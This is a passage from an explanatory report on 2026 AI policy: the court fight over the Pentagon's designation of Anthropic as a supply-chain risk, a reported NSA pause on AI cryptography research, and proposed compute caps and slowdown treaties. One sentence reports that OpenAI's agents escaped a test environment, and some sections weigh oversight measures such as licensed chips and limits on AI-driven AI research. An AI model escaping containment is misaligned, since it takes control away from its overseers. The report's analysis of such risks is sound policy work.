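That left the Pentagon's statement that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk increased as the company became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. The same two restrictions had applied for years, while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April.

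Lin concluded that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary the 2010 law describes, and that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand, when it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

There is strong evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. It is less clear that they acted because of Anthropic's speech rather than its refusal, since Amodei announced the refusal publicly, and the speech and the refusal concerned the same two restrictions. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

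### The appeals court and the dissent

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. They read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, for good reasons or bad. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the company could control what the Pentagon's software would do. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that those intentions were irrelevant.

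Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. This seems to describe correctly how AI models work. The Pentagon tests each version before installing it, but its tests might not reveal every task a model would refuse.

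The majority also cited two incidents. Claude had refused requests from government users, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the second incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Neither incident is strong evidence that it would. The known refusals at the CDC involved the commercial version, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

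Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length from the majority's free speech analysis, which relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a major contract. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term.

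That is a good answer to the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views. But it doesn't fit well with the government's position in California, where it said changes to the model would worry it whatever the contract allowed. If the danger comes from the power to train a model, signing the contract would not have removed it, and every developer that trains its own model poses the same danger. The majority could reply that the refusal showed Anthropic was more likely than others to use that power. But the designation would then depend partly on what a supplier says it believes, which raises the free-speech problem again.

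In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive, subversive acts because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that whoever replaced the company would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, likewise fears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors. CCIA's members have a stake in the matter, but the ruling does seem to give the Pentagon that option.

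The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, and complains that it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The majority had excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and failed to change the secretary's mind. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit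 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### Elected government and the maker's conscience

Voters choose the people who decide when to use military force and can remove them, but they have no such power over Amodei. If a supplier can forbid the use of its product in certain lawful operations, a private company makes part of the country's defence policy. That matters more as AI spreads through the armed forces, since one company's rule could affect intelligence, planning and weapons at the same time. Even if Anthropic has good intentions, a rule that lets it set such limits would also let a supplier with much worse judgement do so.

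Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because commanders cannot plan an operation that depends on permission the company might refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

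The case for letting the maker set limits starts with the ordinary freedom to refuse to sell something for a purpose one thinks is wrong. An engineer who believes a weapon will kill the wrong people should not have to supply it just because the customer is a government. Anthropic had also trained and tested Claude, so it had reason to trust its judgement about where the model would fail. Amodei presented the restrictions to the Pentagon in those terms and said they were not meant to second-guess its military expertise.

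A use can also be lawful without voters having approved it. Suppose the law lets an agency hold millions of records of people's movements and contacts. While analysts have to read the records themselves, the agency can follow only a few people. With a capable model, it could profile everyone in the files without breaking any rule, even though the legislators who wrote the rules never considered that possibility. An AI maker that refuses to help is not overruling a decision the voters have made.

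In most cases, a government can respect both principles by buying from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority reasonably replied that contractors had also built Claude into their work and that checking every use would be slow and expensive. This justifies removing Claude from military systems, but not Hegseth's February ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

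The conflict would be much harder to avoid if every leading developer refused the same use. A handful of companies could then block a policy that an elected government had lawfully chosen, and the government would have a far stronger case for compelling one of them to supply its model. Hegseth was not in that position, since he had told Amodei that there were many other vendors. Because the Pentagon could turn to those vendors, Anthropic's refusal probably did little to prevent either use. But a law passed by Congress would apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

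## Restricting research: the cryptography findings of late 2026

In autumn 2026, the US government reportedly asked several AI companies to pause research in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. A pause on research limits the companies' scientists as well as their models, and it applies to knowledge that nobody has yet.

Most encryption on the internet relies on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to get a very large number. People trust these problems mainly because decades of attempts to solve them have failed, so defenders depend on research into breaking codes. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could solve many of the problems in use today. Nobody has built one, but governments and companies have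 started moving to "post-quantum" methods that should withstand such a machine.

### Published and unpublished findings

Anthropic had already published two code-breaking attacks in July, both found with help from Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a proposed post-quantum method and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold them.

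The results it published on November 30 concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several post-quantum methods rely on hard problems involving lattices. The most prominent result was a new attack, designed for a quantum computer, on the kind of lattice used in the current US standards. Other results strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice method.

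Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the work to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG is a panel of 21 named cryptographers who advise researchers on disclosure, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but still advised continuing the move to the new standards because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old methods. On December 3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

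The findings that alarmed people were different and remain unpublished. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

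Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

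### The reported pause

The companies announced no pause, but several news organisations reported one. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company complied.

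On December 8, the NSA disputed these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This doesn't settle what it asked for, because an agency can ask for a halt in one subject without slowing AI as a whole. Some kind of request seems likely, given that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had rightly taken for itself the decision about "who sees what when" in such research.

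The scope of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic published its lattice papers weeks after it had supposedly paused its cryptography research. It may have finished the work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only research on cryptography in use.

Reuters' sources described proposals that would go further. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see important code-breaking results first, and companies would limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

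Clearances would be awkward for companies that employ experts from many countries. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once the government classified it. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, according to a source who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

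The NSA had tried to influence researchers outside government before. Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The following summer, an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, in a letter that papers at a coming conference might break arms export rules. The employee wrote as a private member, and the agency denied being behind the letter. Stanford's lawyers were worried, so Hellman presented two students' papers himself, and nobody was prosecuted.

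In 1978, the US government used a law on secret inventions to forbid two inventors, including the Wisconsin professor George Davida, from discussing their encryption devices. After protests, it lifted both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981, a study group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who was in the group, dissented.

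Some researchers took part in the system and others ignored it, and it gradually lost importance as the field grew. Its weakness was clear in 1989, when Xerox held back a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Export licensing had the force of law. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department, which took advice from the NSA, classed the program as a munition and told Bernstein to get a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, two to one, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge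 a decision in court.

The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Before it could do so, the government relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available source code after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003 without a binding decision from the appeals court. By then, people had exported one well-known encryption program by printing its code in books, which the rules allowed, and scanning the pages in Europe.

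This history suggests that control is unlikely to last, but it is weaker evidence about whether control is ever justified. Most of the earlier work was about making codes, which helped ordinary people keep secrets and made it harder for the NSA to eavesdrop. The unpublished work of 2026 is about breaking codes that ordinary people rely on, so publishing it could hurt them.

Control is also easier at first because so few organisations have the best models. In the 1970s the NSA had to persuade academics at many universities, while in 2026 a request to three companies could stop much of the leading American work. A company may also find a request hard to refuse. Anthropic had lost two products for weeks after a letter from the Commerce Department, and was still in court against the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A formal rule on clearances would probably face a legal challenge like Bernstein's,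 but if a company agrees to a private request, there is no order to challenge.

### How long secrecy helps

Withholding an attack protects people only until somebody else finds it, and the time that takes has varied widely. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. But in 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept quiet at the NSA's request, and outsiders didn't publish it until about 1990. IBM had already strengthened its own cipher against the attack, but designers elsewhere, who didn't know about it, went on producing ciphers it could break.

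AI probably shortens these periods. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones. The 90-day estimate for China is less informative than it looks, since a rival with an equally good model would still have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing. But a rival now knows there is something to find. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. A request to American companies does not bind anyone abroad, unlike the treaties that some people propose to ban certain AI research.

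Publication helps only if defenders can act on it before attackers do, and here the defenders would be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If two rich companies with full knowledge of the problem need that long, hospitals and small banks will need longer. Publishing the method in December would have given attackers a long head start. Keeping it secret for now seems right, even if the secret lasts only a few months.

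A spy agency can record encrypted traffic today and read it when it learns how, and no later upgrade will protect those recordings. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while few people need to hide their shopping history for that long. For a government, this is an argument for keeping an attack secret even after everyone has upgraded. The argument is somewhat weaker because the agencies most likely to have recorded the traffic are also among the most likely to find the attack themselves.

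The case for hiding which methods are affected is much weaker. To protect its own networks, the NSA had to tell operators what to remove. The software engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared that advice with the agency's usual recommendations and published a likely answer about which methods were affected the same day. Foreign intelligence services could presumably do the same. Ordinary users got rumours instead. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will produce a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes down important systems.

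Officials could have named the affected methods without explaining the attack. Confirming them would have shown a rival where to use its computing power, and the companies reportedly think that enough computing power could plausibly break some encryption. But after the NSA's advice, a rival already had a good idea of which methods to attack.

A pause on research needs a different justification, because withholding results already keeps them from the public. The best one is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, and China can't steal attacks that the companies haven't found. This risk would justify a short pause while a company improves its security, but not an open-ended one, since rivals can continue their own work.

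Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts keeping results secret but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them, and Goldwasser doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the paper in their joint statement.

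The timing strengthens Goldwasser's case. In a July post quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is still choosing replacements for its old cryptographic methods. A flaw found now might mean some extra work for a standards committee, but in ten years it could affect billions of devices.

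Experts disagree about how many flaws there will be. In October, Green feared that AI might far surpass people at breaking codes. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more hopeful because cryptographers tend to build in more protection than they need. Most discoveries would then use up some of that margin and leave time for repairs. If Green is right, each discovery will be more dangerous if it leaks, but defenders will also need to know sooner which replacements they can trust.

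### Who reviews the findings

The NSA protects American systems and also breaks other people's codes, so it has a reason to keep cryptographic weaknesses secret. Seeing companies' results first would give it more chances to do so. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses the companies found, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. Soghoian says those who know about the findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. CIRG also asked AI companies to be more open, including by reporting which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such reports would help defenders choose a replacement without giving attackers a method, but a company that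 has paused its research will have few new results to report.

CIRG's members had two weeks to study the lattice results before the public saw them, and the panel published its conclusions under its own name. By December 7, no independent panel had published a similar assessment of the weaknesses in cryptography that people already use.

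## Proposed limits on computing power and on superintelligence

Some people want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every intellectual task, until somebody knows how to make it safe. Most of these proposals limit the computing power used to build a model, because nobody can measure in advance how intelligent it will be.

### Why computing power is the usual target

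Developers can calculate in advance how much computation they will use, which is an attraction of these limits, as it is of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Computing power is also easier to control than software. In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He explains that software has none of these properties, and that anyone can copy it, change it or send it abroad at almost no cost.

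Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that the most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC, which manufactures the chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Leading developers run the chips in huge data centres that are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

The chips themselves could help enforce a limit. Many phones already run only operating systems that the manufacturer has approved. Aguirre suggests that AI chips with similar features could report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed their licence. The regulator could then turn off a model by not renewing the licences of the chips it runs on.

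Aguirre accepts, however, that computation is only a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. Training a model without biology data can take as much computation as training one with it.

### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all three at the level of the most capable people or above. A system that lacks one of them can remain a tool and is easier to control. Examples are a self-driving car, which acts by itself but only drives, and a brilliant general adviser that can't act without a person. Aguirre would allow such "tool AI" and expects it to deliver much of what people want from AI in medicine, science and education. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more of AI's benefits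 than Aguirre expects. Customers buy AI agents to do many kinds of work with little supervision, which supports that suspicion.

Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any model output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which any model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap matters because a system that thinks much faster than people do could act before anyone had time to check it. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

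Countries that host AI systems would impose the caps. For the caps to work worldwide, the United States and China would each have to decide that they did not want superintelligence, and then agree with other countries on how to check compliance. Aguirre thinks the checks would involve only a handful of large companies.

The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence but would probably be too high to stop a dangerous AGI. For that, Aguirre relies on licences and on liability, the duty to pay for harm. A developer whose system combined all three properties would be liable even if it had not been careless, and its managers could in some cases face criminal charges. The developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. It would therefore have to prove safety, whereas in the June recall Anthropic had to answer a claim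 of danger that the government had not published.

### A treaty to stop training and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set their limit a thousand times lower in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission.

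Developers had already exceeded the upper limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

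The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without getting it, but would struggle to carry out a prohibited one.

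Governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. Monitoring only new chips would be easier, but China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding old ones.

Limiting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that it is feasible here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands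 of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The ban would still be far broader than the NSA's reported request on cryptography, which concerned one subject at a few American companies.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council to run the treaty, and could admit other states. Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could eventually take direct action to disrupt a project. The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until conditions were met such as years of success in alignment research (work on giving AI systems acceptable goals) and a consensus among experts that the methods worked.

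Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their limits would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them then. They also wanted to stop AI development before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Writing code is only part of research, but a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules on use than their draft.

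### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan

AI companies had begun to discuss slowing down by then. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, employees of several companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a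 slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI also supported the request as a company, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its statement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world has to control the pace.

It costs a company little to support tools that it may never have to use. The tools would still be valuable, because a government that decided to slow AI development tomorrow would have no tested way to confirm that other countries were doing the same.

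In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development.

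Under this plan, the government could stop a company from training a model, releasing it or using it internally if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process", which would rule out a repeat of the June order (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is so weak.

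Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a model with significantly greater abilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors, one after another, without people understanding what is happening. Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using, so the rule would depend heavily on evaluators inside the company.

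| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | No fixed amount; the government can block a risky run |
| Limit on use | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Existing models stay in use, with large groups of chips monitored | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Who decides | National governments, under an agreement that includes the US and China | A council led by the US and China | The US government |
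| What stays legal | Tool AI, and more powerful systems with a licence | Existing models and AI for specific tasks | Development that passes the tests, at a slower pace |

Anthropic has started to apply the plan to itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

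Lifland has tried to estimate how much time such steps gain. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued as AI progress accelerated, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to slow the field, and that a repeated wait does more than a single postponement.

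### Why rivals might hold back

Axios calls the position of the AI companies a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. If countries were in the same position, each would cheat on an agreement whenever it could.

Carlsmith gives an example in which the incentives are less harsh. Suppose your country and a rival could both rush to build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if you build it first and 60% if the rival does, perhaps because your engineers are more careful. If both of you hold back, the risk falls to 10% because there is more time for safety work.

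Give extinction a value of 0 and a future that your country leads a value of 1. A future that neither country dominates has a value of s, somewhere in between. If the rival holds back, your two choices are worth:

rushing = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

holding back = 0.9 × s

Holding back is better when 0.9 × s is more than 0.5, that is, when s is more than about 0.56. A government can meet this condition without being generous, because it only has to think that sharing the future is worth a bit more than half as much as leading it.

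If the rival rushes, the answer changes. Holding back then leaves you with a 40% chance of survival in a world the rival leads. Rushing gives you some chance of being first, with better odds of survival and a future you prefer. To put numbers on this, suppose a future led by the rival is worth 0.5, a shared future is worth 0.75, and each side has an even chance of winning if both rush. The values to your country are:

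| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each side's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who expects the other to leave will go after a hare too. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both stable outcomes, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma only the outcome that is worse for both is stable.

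With the values in the table, your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that estimate, while repeated public claims that the other side is bound to cheat could lower it until both sides rush. Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

The result also depends on how much the two sides dislike each other. If a government values a shared future halfway between a world led by its own country and one led by its rival, holding back remains the right response to a rival that holds back, as long as the rival-led world is worth more than about 0.11. Below that, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction would value a shared future at 0.5 and would rush even if the rival held back.

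Beliefs about the danger matter even more. An official who thinks the risk from rushing is only 10% gains no safety by waiting, and may not want an agreement. Carlsmith accepts that at least one important player may think this way. Persuading that player that the risk is real would help, but an inspection scheme alone would not do so.

### How long a delay is worth

Even a perfectly enforced limit could lead to preventable deaths each year if safe superintelligence could cure most diseases. Bostrom analysed this problem in 2026 from the point of view of people alive today. As Carlsmith summarises the argument, a delay helps them only if it reduces the risk from AI faster than their risk of dying from other causes accumulates. Bostrom concludes that a slowdown of a few years at most is usually in their interest, even if the risk from AI starts as high as 99%.

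Suppose the current risk of disaster from superintelligence is p, another year of safety work would reduce it by d, and the yearly chance of dying from something else is m. If safe superintelligence would remove all other dangers, waiting a year is worthwhile when:

(1 − m) × (1 − p + d) > 1 − p

The left side is the chance of surviving both the year and then the arrival of superintelligence. The right side is the chance of surviving if developers go ahead now. When m is small, the condition is roughly d > m × (1 − p).

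Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year for m, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming that the average person has about 40 years left. Carlsmith's figure seems more suitable for a delay of a few years, since it is close to the share of people who would die each year. For the risk to civilisation's survival from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

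The best length of delay depends heavily on which figure is used. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today, one year of work reduces it by 4 percentage points, and each further year reduces it by half as much as the year before. The best delay is then one year with Bostrom's figure, three years with Carlsmith's figure for individuals, and six years with the figure for civilisation.

Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and therefore favours a delay of at least a few years. This seems reasonable if safety work makes steady progress, but the example also shows that a delay can be too long. The chance that civilisation survives would be 80% if developers went ahead at once, 87% after a six-year delay and about 85% after a 30-year delay. For someone alive today, waiting 30 years would be worse than not waiting. The consensus among experts that the treaty requires could take that long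 to reach, and Carlsmith criticises campaigners who ask for near certainty without considering how fast the risk is falling.

The other dangers could also change during a delay. Existing AI might make waiting more dangerous by helping people design pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it might also make waiting safer by improving medicine. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) finds that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase the total risk if the danger from AI is comparatively small. Both calculations assume that safe superintelligence would end every other danger, which probably overstates the harm of delay.

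### Better algorithms and hidden projects

A limit measured in FLOP weakens as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped, a group with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. A single discovery can also greatly reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

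Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. AI that does research could speed it up again. Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but the limit would eventually apply to ordinary computers. They could also restrict research, as the treaty would. Carlsmith thinks a country can enforce such a ban at home fairly well but can't easily confirm that a rival is doing the same. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against it. Finding every secret AI project would require frightening powers of surveillance.

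The software developer Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce, even if no government ran a secret project. He pointed out that the same chips are used for AI and computer games, and that gamers could join their machines over the internet to train a model. He admitted that this would be difficult to organise. It would also be slow, since the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and home connections are much slower than the cables in a data centre. Howard's argument is stronger for a cap that has to last for decades than for one that has to last a few years.

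Carlsmith similarly concludes that a large group of countries could probably be reasonably confident for a few years that nobody was building a catastrophically dangerous system, but that a ban lasting decades might well fail. If so, governments should know before a ban starts what safety work they want to finish while it lasts.

### Advantage to authoritarian rivals

A limit that applies only in democracies could give authoritarian states time to catch up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in August, before Amodei published the detailed plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks compared an AI regulator to a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China adopted no such rules.

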